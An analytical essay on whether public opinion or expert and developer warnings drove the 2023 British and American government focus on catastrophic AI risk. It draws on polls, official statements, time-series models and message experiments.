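In November 2026, Americans voted on the data centers that run AI, if not on AI itself. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

These results show that AI can produce electoral pressure, but they are poor evidence of pressure over catastrophic risk. Opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reported growing concern about AI's environmental effects. Some people may have voted against a data centre because they feared AI itself, but we can't tell them apart in the vote totals from people who feared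 a higher bill.

In a ballot measure, unlike an election for office, voters also decide a single issue, so they do not have to weigh a data centre against inflation. A voter who opposes a data centre could still choose a candidate who supports it if that candidate is more convincing on prices.

As an issue, job loss falls somewhere between local costs and catastrophe. In the March 2026 Fox poll, 59% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, but only 31% of employed voters worried about losing their own within five years. A month later, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 56% thought AI hurt job creation and 63% thought it hurt privacy.

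The same gap existed in Britain at the time of the turn. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare et al., 2025) cites a May 2023 survey in which 64% of British adults expected a net loss of jobs but 14% worried about their current one. The share of Britons fairly or very worried about the automation of their own type of work rose from 18% in 2019 to 28% in early 2025. Voters often judge a government by the national economy as well as by their own finances, so fear of national job losses could lose a government votes even among people who feel secure in their own jobs.

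Trippenbach and colleagues compared these themes directly by testing messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which were most likely to move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers want to find the best way to mobilise the public over AI, so they had no obvious reason to understate the appeal of warnings about extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose with news coverage of suicides linked to AI chatbots.

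People support action against catastrophe when asked. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The two goals get equal approval in the poll, but evidence from messages and ballots suggests that jobs and local costs are much more likely to get people to attend a meeting or vote.

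### Official emphasis after 2023

If voters had pushed governments into the 2023 turn, official interest in catastrophic risk should have risen and fallen with public concern. In 2025, official interest fell while public concern mostly did not. The American government retreated from the issue under Trump, and Britain retreated less sharply in February, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. General concern held steady in Pew's series and rose in Fox's, to 63% by December 2025. Only concern about extinction dipped, and it had recovered by the middle of the year.

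Both countries had changed governments in the meantime, so the retreat may reflect the new leaders' views more than their voters'. It at least suggests that the new leaders did not expect to lose votes over it.

Trump's statements in autumn 2026 are harder to interpret. In September, the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"* (2026) reported that he had rejected fears of AI destroying humanity. By early November he did not mind guardrails if they kept the US ahead of China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

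He softened his tone around an election, while concern was rising, and took a harder line on regulation about two weeks after the vote. Electoral pressure would produce roughly this pattern, but the evidence is only three statements to different audiences, and advisers, companies or new systems can also change a president's mind. Even so, electoral pressure is a more plausible explanation here than for the 2023 turn, when concern was lower and no national election was near.

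### The weak-pressure explanation

The claim that weak electoral pressure allowed governments to neglect catastrophic AI risk fits the evidence from before 2023. Americans acknowledged the danger when asked, mildly supported regulation and knew little about the subject. No party could expect to lose an election by ignoring the risk.

This does not prove that weak pressure caused the neglect. The US science council had its own reason in 2016, the belief that AGI was decades away, and might have given the same advice even if the public had been more frightened. Pressure also seems to have been almost as weak when the neglect ended. Gallup found virtually nobody naming technology in either September 2022 or April 2023, yet the British prime minister's office had published the phrase "existential threats" by late May. Weak pressure left governments free to either neglect the risk or take it up.

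The necessity claim, that neglect could end only when pressure grew, fits the evidence much less well. Governments issued statements, founded institutes and, in the United States, imposed reporting duties while AI was near the bottom of almost every list of issues. The claim might still hold for more demanding measures, such as strict laws that companies fight. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues that get little public attention, and that campaigns can change policy by drawing more attention to an issue.

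The best reply is that politicians may act on votes they expect later, so electoral pressure can exist before anybody mentions AI to a pollster. Scherer argued in 2017 that opinion could change quickly because nearly half the public knew little about AI, and that a single book or news story could turn the undecided into strong supporters of regulation. His example was Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 exposé of dangerous cars, which was soon followed by national regulation of American carmakers. A minister in 2023 who saw half the public admit to some fear of AI could reasonably have wanted a safety policy in place before the first disaster.

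This reply explains why many people express concern when asked but few name the issue as a priority, and issue rankings cannot refute it. But this hidden concern was already widespread in 2015, and politicians did not act then in anticipation of how people might vote. If they did in 2023, it was probably because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made an incident seem closer. The reply therefore still needs a common shock to explain why politicians acted when they did, even though it holds that they cared how voters would react later.

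The electoral reward for preventive action was also doubtful. If voters reward disaster relief but not preparation, as Healy and Malhotra found, a leader who only wanted votes might do better to wait. Voters may value prevention more than this finding suggests, but electoral pressure depends on what politicians believe voters value.

Surveys can measure those beliefs, at least among people who advise politicians. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff were surveyed in April and picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the November elections. Inflation was picked by 93%, and AI or data centres by 6%. Staff could still have expected AI to decide a few close races, or to matter more by 2028. But concern was higher than in 2023 and the category included data centres, so few politicians in 2023 are likely to have expected more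 votes to depend on catastrophic risk alone.

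## Finding out what officials were responding to

Officials who explained the 2023 turn mostly credited AI's developers, other experts and their own experiences with the technology. They often mentioned the public, but usually as people to protect and reassure. This is evidence against the view that voters led the turn, but it is weaker than it might seem because leaders choose their reasons partly for how they sound.

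### How far to believe a stated reason

A prime minister who acts on expert advice sounds responsible, and one who acts on a poll sounds weak. Even a leader whom voters had moved might therefore credit the experts. The value of such a statement depends on a ratio:

*P*(credits experts | experts were the cause) / *P*(credits experts | voters were the cause)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that leaders giving speeches credit experts 90% of the time when experts moved them and 70% of the time when voters did. Someone who thought the two causes equally likely, and then heard a leader credit experts, should be only 56% sure that experts were the cause. In private, leaders have less reason to hide an interest in votes. If leaders moved by voters credited experts only 30% of the time in private, and the 90% stayed the same, that person could be 75% sure. The example shows why a private record,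 or the account of someone who has left office, is usually better evidence than a speech.

Later accounts have their own faults, because people forget things and acquire new interests. After the Bletchley summit, Sunak interviewed the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* reports that Sunak did not challenge Musk's claims that work would become optional. But in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, the host, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, remembered Sunak objecting that work is about purpose. The Musk interview was streamed live, so anyone can check these accounts against it, which isn't possible for a private meeting in Downing Street.

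### Sunak's speeches

In his June speech to the technology industry, Sunak said "I know people are concerned", and in the next sentence cited warnings from AI's pioneers. He said this was why leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety. He mentioned public concern first, so he may have meant it as a reason to act. But he did not indicate how he knew people were concerned, and he may have cited the pioneers to explain why they were. If so, Sunak himself thought the public was responding to an elite cue.

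Sunak was just as indirect when someone at the same event asked whether he believed in an existential risk. *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (Hughes, 2023) reports that he began with jobs and misuse, then spoke of risks "that some would call existential" and that others ranked with pandemics or nuclear war. He called this concerning. The comparison came from the extinction statement, and one of its signatories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, was on stage with him.

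Sunak explained his reasoning more clearly in an October speech. He argued that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, leaders had a responsibility to take them seriously and act. He did not mention polls, letters from constituents or the coming election. He spoke of the public mainly as an audience with "new fears", and promised them "peace of mind" three times.

Sunak also twice described his course as "the right thing, not the easy thing", and said that he would not put short-term demands ahead of the country's long-term interest. These remarks are weak evidence against the voters-led account. Taken literally, they conflict with it, because a policy that voters are demanding is easy to adopt, but politicians often call popular policies brave. Sunak may also have meant only that good news is more pleasant to deliver, since the "easy speech" he said he would have preferred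 to give was about AI's opportunities.

The promises of peace of mind are ambiguous too. They suggest that public worry mattered to the government, but they don't show why. Sunak may have wanted to avoid losing votes, or he may have wanted people to trust AI enough to use it. The second motive has better support. LBC's *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks* (2023) quotes the official summary of a Cabinet discussion of AI on 18 April, before Sunak had publicly endorsed any concern about catastrophe. Ministers agreed on "the vital importance of retaining public confidence in its use" and wanted regulation that kept people safe without preventing innovation. Ministers who hoped that AI would make the economy grow had reason to care about public fear even if it didn't affect how people voted.

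Sunak's decision not to rush AI regulation is stronger evidence of what he was responding to than his statements are. In September, 60% of Britons told Ipsos that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. A month later, he said that not rushing to regulate was a point of principle. He was still defending that choice in 2026, when he pointed out on the Tools and Weapons podcast that his government had passed no new AI regulation. A prime minister who took his AI policy from the polls would probably have promised a law. Sunak instead offered testing, which voters also liked and the companies were willing to accept.

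### Inside Downing Street

Sunak's first encounter with ChatGPT did not lead to a policy. Clarke's *Matt Clifford* (2025) reports that Clifford, an investor who later advised Sunak on AI, saw a demonstration in the summer of 2022 and arranged for Sunak, who was not yet prime minister, to meet Sam Altman of OpenAI. Sunak was impressed, but several of Clarke's sources said that he did not immediately grasp the implications and that the worldwide reaction to ChatGPT's release caught him off guard.

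This is some of the best evidence that the public mattered. Sunak saw the technology privately and did little, then acted after millions of people had used it. Their excitement may have convinced him that AI was important, which is a real influence but differs from a demand for protection against catastrophe. Clarke describes the reaction as a conversation about AI's power to transform economies. But by the spring of 2023, Sunak had also become prime minister, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and more experts were warning about AI's dangers.

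The warnings that reached ministers came largely from experts. The speakers at the April Cabinet meeting were the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the government's chief scientific adviser. Downing Street gave disinformation as an example of what they discussed. LBC reported that when Sunak's spokesman was asked whether ministers had considered an existential threat, he replied that the government was "well aware of the potential risks" from AGI. That was five weeks before the joint statement with the three executives. But the spokesman was answering a question, as poll respondents do, so his reply is weak evidence that the subject was already a priority.

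*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) draws on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews and describes several private briefings. Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, told Britain's most senior civil servant that the White House had recently heard a warning from OpenAI and Anthropic executives, who could not fully explain their own models' behaviour. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing voice deepfake. Hassabis briefed Sunak on whether AI posed an existential threat, and Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister about the persuasive power of a superintelligence.

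De Zoete was in a position to turn such warnings into policy. The UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading the AI strategy that included the summit and the safety institute. But Dunn gives few exact dates, which makes the timing of the briefings difficult to compare with that of the polls.

Dunn also writes that Sunak understood that people found AI "weird and frightening". Dunn does not say whether Sunak learned this from polling, conversations or his own reaction. Another of Dunn's interviewees remembered Nick Clegg, then the chief lobbyist for Facebook's owner, Meta, complaining that the government's focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Clegg evidently thought that fear was spreading from the government to the public. YouGov's British polls found little sign of that, but the complaint suggests that one of the industry's best-connected lobbyists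 did not think ministers were giving in to voters.

There are two accounts of the decisive meeting on 24 May, when Sunak received Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Sunak said on Tools and Weapons that the three executives came to tell him their technology was improving faster than even they had expected, and that political leaders needed to prepare for new risks. He thought about this overnight, and the next day he told his staff that they had to do something and that world leaders needed a dedicated forum. He called this the "particular moment that led to the summit".

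TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TIME also reports that he invited them to the summit during the meeting, whereas in his own account he had the idea afterwards.

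The declaration sounds like the extinction statement, which was published six days later. TIME's sources may have merged the two events. Or Sunak may have known about the extinction statement in advance, since people sign such documents before publication. In that case, the public's reaction to it cannot have prompted his question. The UK government statement issued on the day of the meeting does not establish who brought up the risks.

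Sunak now advises both Anthropic and Microsoft, and his account, which he gave to Microsoft's president, makes the AI companies look responsible. TIME's account makes Sunak look alert. It also makes it slightly more plausible that voters had some influence, because in it he arrived already worried, and public unease may have contributed to that worry. In both accounts, though, the risks came up in a conversation with developers, and nobody mentions voters.

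Sunak mentioned opposition inside the government from officials who were nervous about organising a new kind of global summit in six months. He did not say that anyone had questioned whether it would be popular. In evidence to UK MPs, Clifford gave a technical reason for the summit's approach. He said nobody knew how much more capable AI would become over the next twelve months, so it was important to look at existing risks that it might amplify.

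Sunak later argued on the podcast that citizens who think AI is unsafe are likely to turn against it, and that a serious accident could lead to an overreaction and "very cumbersome regulation". This is close to the idea that politicians act on pressure they expect to face. But he was explaining why he disagreed with the Trump administration, so he may not have reasoned this way in 2023. He also presented the backlash as a danger to the technology, and did not mention his party's chances of re-election.

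In *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott 2026), Sunak said he regretted not talking to the country more about the coming changes and not giving people the reassurance they needed. He now thinks AI should be among a prime minister's top three priorities, but none of the five he announced in January 2023 was about AI. A leader under strong public pressure over AI would have had good reason to talk to voters about it. Sunak's admission is more believable because it reflects badly on him, though most of his regret concerned jobs and public services, and he said little about catastrophe.

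### The White House

Biden's aides said that demonstrations of AI had alarmed him. In *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, recalled that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how three seconds of a recording could be turned into an entire fake conversation. Biden also believed that the government had been late to deal with social media and that young people's mental health had suffered as a result.

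The president's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and so did the Cabinet. Biden also questioned executives and civil society groups. At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave Biden more to worry about. The film reached cinemas in July 2023, too late to have started the administration's work on AI, and Reed suggested that Biden was already concerned. Voters could watch the same film, so it is a small example of a common shock.

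Reed and his colleagues gave these accounts to promote an executive order that Biden was about to sign, and a curious, engaged president made a good story. They did not mention polls to Boak and O'Brien, but White House staff seldom would, so the subjects of the stories are more telling. Voice cloning, scams against older people and harm to teenagers are dangers that ordinary voters could recognise. Only the anecdote about the film involves an AI out of control.

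Boak and O'Brien also report that labour unions, civil rights groups and other Democratic allies pressed the White House to address the "real-world harms" of AI. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials. Such groups can mobilise voters, so a Democratic president had electoral reasons to listen to them. The executive order covered workers' rights, civil rights and privacy, and the voters-led account may well be right about those parts. But these allies were not asking for protection from AI that evades human control, so the clauses on catastrophic risk need another explanation.

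Officials may have been responding in part to former president Barack Obama. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites aides who said he helped draft the policy. Obama could not run for president again, so he had no votes to win for himself, though he could still have wanted to win votes for his party.

It is harder to tell what members of Congress were responding to, because a hearing doesn't show what prompted their questions. At the Senate hearing in May, Blumenthal's own concerns were close to those of the unions and civil rights groups.

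### Expert networks and their funding

Some critics argue that wealthy donors drove the turn, and that the public either had no part in it or learned its fears from groups the donors paid for. Their usual target is Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Open Philanthropy gave the think tank CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Two former CSET experts, Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, joined the Biden administration around early 2021.

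If experts like these shaped the catastrophic-risk clauses, they did so without needing pressure from voters. But they entered the government almost two years before ChatGPT, and the White House did not mention catastrophic risk prominently until late 2023. Their presence could explain why officials had ideas ready when the subject became urgent, but not why it became urgent when it did.

David Sacks, an investor and then Trump's adviser on AI, went further and claimed that the money had changed public opinion. According to Fortune (2025), he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the American figure. Fortune also quoted a reply defending the funding as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" that aimed to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

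The comparison is very weak evidence because China and the United States also differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people see a new technology. A better test would compare Americans before and after the spending, or those who had seen the campaigns with those who had not. In 2015, before most of this activity, 44% of Americans told Monmouth's interviewers that they were worried about AI as a threat to human existence, so the donors did not create such fears, though they may have increased them.

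### Polls as political tools

The British government paid attention to public opinion. It ran its own tracker, and before the Bletchley summit it commissioned the polling company Deltapoll to interview about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries. The interviews took place on 9–13 October, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. Sunak had announced the summit four months earlier, so the survey cannot have influenced his decision to hold it.

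The Deltapoll survey could have influenced how Sunak presented the AI Safety Institute. It asked people whether they would support a government-backed institute that tested powerful AI, and 62% of Britons agreed. Sunak announced one thirteen days after the interviews ended, and the government published the survey the next day. Ministers must have had such a body in mind when they commissioned the question. They may have wanted to know whether it would be popular, or to have a favourable number ready for the launch. A bad result might have made them hesitate, but much of the work would probably have continued anyway. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as putting the existing taskforce on a permanent footing.

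The choice of countries also suggests that the survey was a diplomatic tool, which could show other governments that their citizens would accept safety testing. Deltapoll interviewed people in all seven G7 countries, plus Singapore and South Korea. A government worried only about British votes would not have needed to know what people in Singapore thought. In every country a majority accepted testing, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore.

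Deltapoll also put the extinction statement to the public, almost word for word. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least 47% of Germans took neither side. This fits permissive opinion, in which many people are in favour, few are against, and a large group has no firm view. The government was also asking the public whether they agreed with a sentence that experts had written, which is roughly the reverse of voters setting the agenda.

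PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reported another British poll in the week of the summit, too late to affect it. Of 2,060 people, 76% thought it was important for Britain to host the event. But only 18% wanted the government to focus more on AI's risks than on its opportunities, while 25% wanted the opposite and 46% wanted an equal focus. 55% thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Voters supported the summit but would probably have planned it differently, since Sunak had made it mostly about risks and given those companies seats at it.

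In the United States, campaigners brought polls to politicians. The AI Policy Institute began work in August 2023 to show lawmakers that voters were concerned about AI. Its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023), warned that policymakers needed to legislate if they did not want to be "out of touch with Americans". Even if no voter changes their mind, a poll can make politicians expect electoral pressure by showing them a worry they had not noticed. It can also mislead them if they assume that people who express concern when a pollster asks about AI will vote on the issue.

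Comparing the dates of the two polls with those of the official acts rules out much of their possible influence:

| Official act in 2023 | Could the AI Policy Institute's first poll have influenced it? | Could the Deltapoll survey have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| British joint statement, 24 May | No | No |
| Summit announcement, June | No | No |
| American voluntary commitments, 21 July | No | No |
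| AI Safety Institute announcement, 26 October | Possibly, but its audience was American | Yes, mainly the presentation |
| American executive order, 30 October | Yes | Only if Britain shared the results early |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Possibly, through American officials | Yes, by reassuring other governments |

The executive order is the most important act that the AI Policy Institute could have influenced. Biden signed it eleven weeks after the institute's launch, so aides had time to read the poll and feel safer about imposing duties on companies. But the order built on the voluntary commitments and on months of meetings, most of which came before the poll. Boak and O'Brien report that Biden met his aides to finalise the text on 26 October, the day before Britain published the Deltapoll results. Neither Reed nor the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, mentioned either poll in that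 article.

The institute was also aiming mainly at legislators, and Congress did not pass the kind of law it wanted that year. Years of such polling do not seem to have persuaded Capitol Hill that elections would depend on AI, since few congressional staff picked it in the 2026 Punchbowl News survey.

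## Using models and experiments to separate leading from following

Dates show which group changed first, but not whether it influenced the others. Two methods give better evidence of influence. Time-series models test whether changes in one group's attention help predict later changes in another's. In experiments, researchers show a warning to randomly chosen participants and compare their answers with those of participants who did not see it. The main time-series study of AI covers 2017–2019 and the largest experiments took place in 2024, so neither directly tests what happened in 2023.

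### How a vector autoregression works

A vector autoregression is a set of linked forecasts. To predict how much Congress will talk about AI this week, the model looks at how much Congress, the public and the newspapers each talked about it in recent weeks. It then forecasts the public and the newspapers in the same way. With two weeks of history, the equation for Congress is

*C*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁*C*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂*C*ₜ₋₂ + *p*₁*P*ₜ₋₁ + *p*₂*P*ₜ₋₂ + *n*₁*N*ₜ₋₁ + *n*₂*N*ₜ₋₂ + error

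Here *C*, *P* and *N* are the attention that Congress, the public and the newspapers give to AI, and *t* is the week. If *p*₁ or *p*₂ clearly differs from zero, the public's past attention helps predict Congress's later attention, even after accounting for the past attention of Congress and the newspapers. Researchers then say that the public leads Congress.

This is still only prediction, so a common cause could explain the result. A researcher can add suspected common causes to the model, such as the release of a new AI system, but not ones that nobody thought to measure.

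### Congress and the public, 2017–2019

Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets containing the hashtag #AI, the 1,477 congressional tweets about AI and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, and counted each by week. The first set of models compared two groups' activity in the same week. The table shows how much more than usual Congress tweeted when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if there were none.

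| Subject of the tweets | Rise in congressional tweets | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation and the economy | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

For AI in general, the reverse effect was only 2.4%, but much of this contrast may be arithmetic. In a simple same-week regression, the percentage change is

*r* × *σ* / *μ*

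where *r* is the correlation between the two groups, and *σ* and *μ* are the standard deviation and average of the group that responds. The correlation is the same in both directions. The two percentages can therefore differ only because one group's output varies more, relative to its average, than the other's.

Congress usually posted about seven tweets a week on AI and the public about 31,000, so one or two extra tweets was a large percentage increase for Congress. Schiff's models also adjust for trends, so the formula is only approximate here. But the *p*-values for AI in general were almost identical in the two directions, at 0.003 and 0.002, as one would expect if both regressions reflected the same correlation. The difference in percentages is therefore a weak reason to rule out a hidden common cause.

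Schiff's vector autoregression is better evidence of which came first, because it uses attention in the previous two weeks to predict attention in the next. In that model, public attention rose before congressional attention did, and Congress had no clear effect on the public. Public attention accounted for only about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. That figure depends partly on a technical choice, because when two groups' attention changes in the same week, the method has to attribute the shared change to one of them.

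The public again appeared to lead on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. This fits poorly with the idea that voters led the 2023 turn, because warnings of harm have more in common with ethics than with economic growth. But members of Congress posted only 413 tweets about ethics in three years, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Schiff did not measure attention to catastrophic risk, though the paper mentions that the Department of Homeland Security had identified a "Threat to Humanity" frame in 2017.

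The people who tweet about AI are also a poor stand-in for voters. Schiff notes that they are likely to be younger, more educated and more often male than the population, though this also makes them similar to the people who contact their representatives. Only about 5% of the public tweets touched on ethics, compared with 19% on innovation. A search for #AI probably also picks up researchers and companies promoting their products. If so, some of the public's apparent influence on Congress came from experts and industry, which would support the view that leaders moved before the public.

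### Whom Congress follows

In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) compared members of Congress and 36 media outlets with four separate samples of Twitter users: about 25,000 Americans chosen at random, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, and 10,000 supporters of each party. They sorted every original tweet these groups posted in 2013 and 2014 into 46 political issues, and used the previous seven days of tweets to predict the next day's.

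The table shows what their model predicts when a group that had been ignoring an issue devotes 10% of its attention to it for one day. The figures are the extra attention from members of Congress, in percentage points, added up over the following 15 days.

| Group that turns to the issue | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the member's own party | About 3 | About 3 |
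| Supporters of the other party | 2.5 | 2 |
| People who follow the news | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

Members of Congress followed the public more than they led it, but they mainly followed their own supporters. The general public's real influence was probably smaller than its row in the table suggests, because most people seldom discuss politics and so rarely shift their attention by ten points. Barberá and colleagues also found that party supporters had more influence on issues they cared about, such as gun violence for Democrats, while the general public had no more influence on the issues it cared about most than on others.

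Members of Congress respond most to their party's supporters, but in 2023 neither party's supporters had made catastrophic AI risk their cause. Any pressure from voters would therefore have had to come mostly from the general public, to which members respond least. Members were slightly more responsive to the general public in 2014, an election year, but 2023 was not one.

These results may not carry over to the 2023 turn. The study's 46 issues did not include AI, and it measured what members of Congress talked about, which can differ from the policies they support. The turn also took place mainly in Downing Street and the White House, whose leaders answer to a whole country and might pay more attention to the general public than a member of Congress.

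### Showing people warnings

Experiments can test whether warnings frighten people without relying on real government warnings. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* describes an early attempt by Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that aims to raise public awareness of such dangers. In surveys of 500 Americans and Dutch people, each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about it, and then answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

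In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran a second study, in which 350 Americans each saw one of seven articles or videos. Average concern rose in every group, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. It rose least among those who saw a Fox News video of the White House responding to worries about AI, and a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell was among the items that raised it most. This is weak evidence that experts frighten people more than governments do, because each group had only 50 people, participants trusted Fox less than the other outlets, and the White House video raised estimates of the likelihood of extinction about as much as a piece from *The Economist* did.

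The bigger weakness is that neither study describes a control group. Someone who estimates the chance of extinction, watches a video about extinction and then estimates the chance again can guess what the researchers are hoping for. Some people may also change their answer because they have had longer to think. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the warnings' effect.

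For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in one style so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

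The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Participants still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms, such as job losses and misinformation, than a catastrophe. Warnings can therefore change opinions, but showing people five at once had a modest effect. In YouGov's 2023 wording test, quoting the pause letter's warning hardly changed support for a pause.

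By 2024 many participants had probably heard the argument already, so the same headlines might have had more effect a year earlier. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave readings on AI safety to AI experts, who presumably knew the argument best, and found a slight rise in concern, too small to distinguish from chance.

Warnings can also change what people want done. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Roniger tested frightening and hopeful messages about extinction on 1,200 Americans. Fear strongly affected how much risk people saw and whether they supported a pause. Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on whether people believed it would work. Republicans saw more risk than other participants but supported regulation less.

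Other experiments rank messages by how compelling people find them. Trippenbach and colleagues showed each participant 15 sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked higher than those about existential risk, so some kinds of catastrophe may be easier to campaign on than others. But participants had to pick a most compelling message even if none of the four persuaded them, so the method cannot show how many people any message persuaded.

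These experiments can look inconsistent with the British polls, in which opinion hardly moved during the government's busiest six months on AI. The difference could simply be exposure. Suppose that a real warning has the full effect Georgiadis measured, 6.8 points, but reaches a fifth of the public, and that half the effect lasts until the next poll. The average estimate would rise by

6.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

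which an ordinary poll would miss. The share who saw the warning is invented, but Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted.

None of these experiments fully tests the leaders-first account, because none gave people the same warning from different speakers. An elite-cue experiment would show everyone the same words and randomly attribute them to Sunak, Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive or nobody. If the name made no difference, any change in opinion would come from the argument rather than the speaker.

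### Trying the technology

The common-shock account can also be partly tested by experiment. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British adults of working age use generative AI. Using it did not make people feel more at risk and left them with a more positive view of the technology. The paper is about automation, so the risk is probably to people's work. Still, the result makes it less likely that voters became alarmed just by trying ChatGPT. If its release was a shock to the public, it may have worked mainly through news and conversation.

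Local politicians' views shifted over the same period as the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials in spring 2022 and about 500 in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

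Most of these officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so few of them can have been under much pressure from constituents over it. Something else evidently changed their views. The new systems are an obvious possible cause, but the pause letter and other expert warnings also came between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

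### Following leaders when the parties agree

The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of elite cues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In it, people receive messages from politicians, experts and journalists, and those who follow politics receive the most. They tend to reject messages that they recognise as conflicting with their loyalties and accept the rest. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever accepted ideas come to mind first. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is therefore

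*P*(receives it) × *P*(accepts it, having received it)

Attentive voters move apart when the parties disagree, because they know which side to reject. If elites agree, nobody has a partisan reason to resist, and the people who pay most attention should move furthest toward the elite position. The second pattern is the relevant one for 2023, because early American policymaking on AI looked bipartisan (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*).

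The polls do not clearly show the pattern Zaller's account predicts, in which concern rises more among people who follow politics closely. In Pew's series, concern rose slightly less among Americans who had heard a lot about AI than among those who had heard a little, though hearing about AI is only a rough measure of following politics. Elites also sent mixed messages, sometimes in a single speech, as Sunak did in October.

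Zaller's final step, that people answer from whatever comes to mind, fits the 2023 polls better. If it's right, many people will express concern when a pollster mentions extinction, few will raise it themselves, and small changes in a question can change the answers. This explains how people answered the polls, but it doesn't show that leaders caused their concern.

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used repeated interviews with the same people and found that voters often choose a politician first and adopt that politician's policies afterwards. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush and Al Gore disagreed about investing Social Security funds in the stock market. Voters who learned where the candidates stood tended to move towards the position of the candidate they already preferred.

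Lenz's account applies only if a leader takes a position that voters notice. In the United States no leader plainly named catastrophic AI risk until the autumn of 2023, so the account can't explain the earlier rise in general concern. In Britain it predicts that Conservative voters became more worried than Labour voters after Sunak's speeches in June. National totals can't test this, because a rise among one party's voters could cancel out a fall among the other's.

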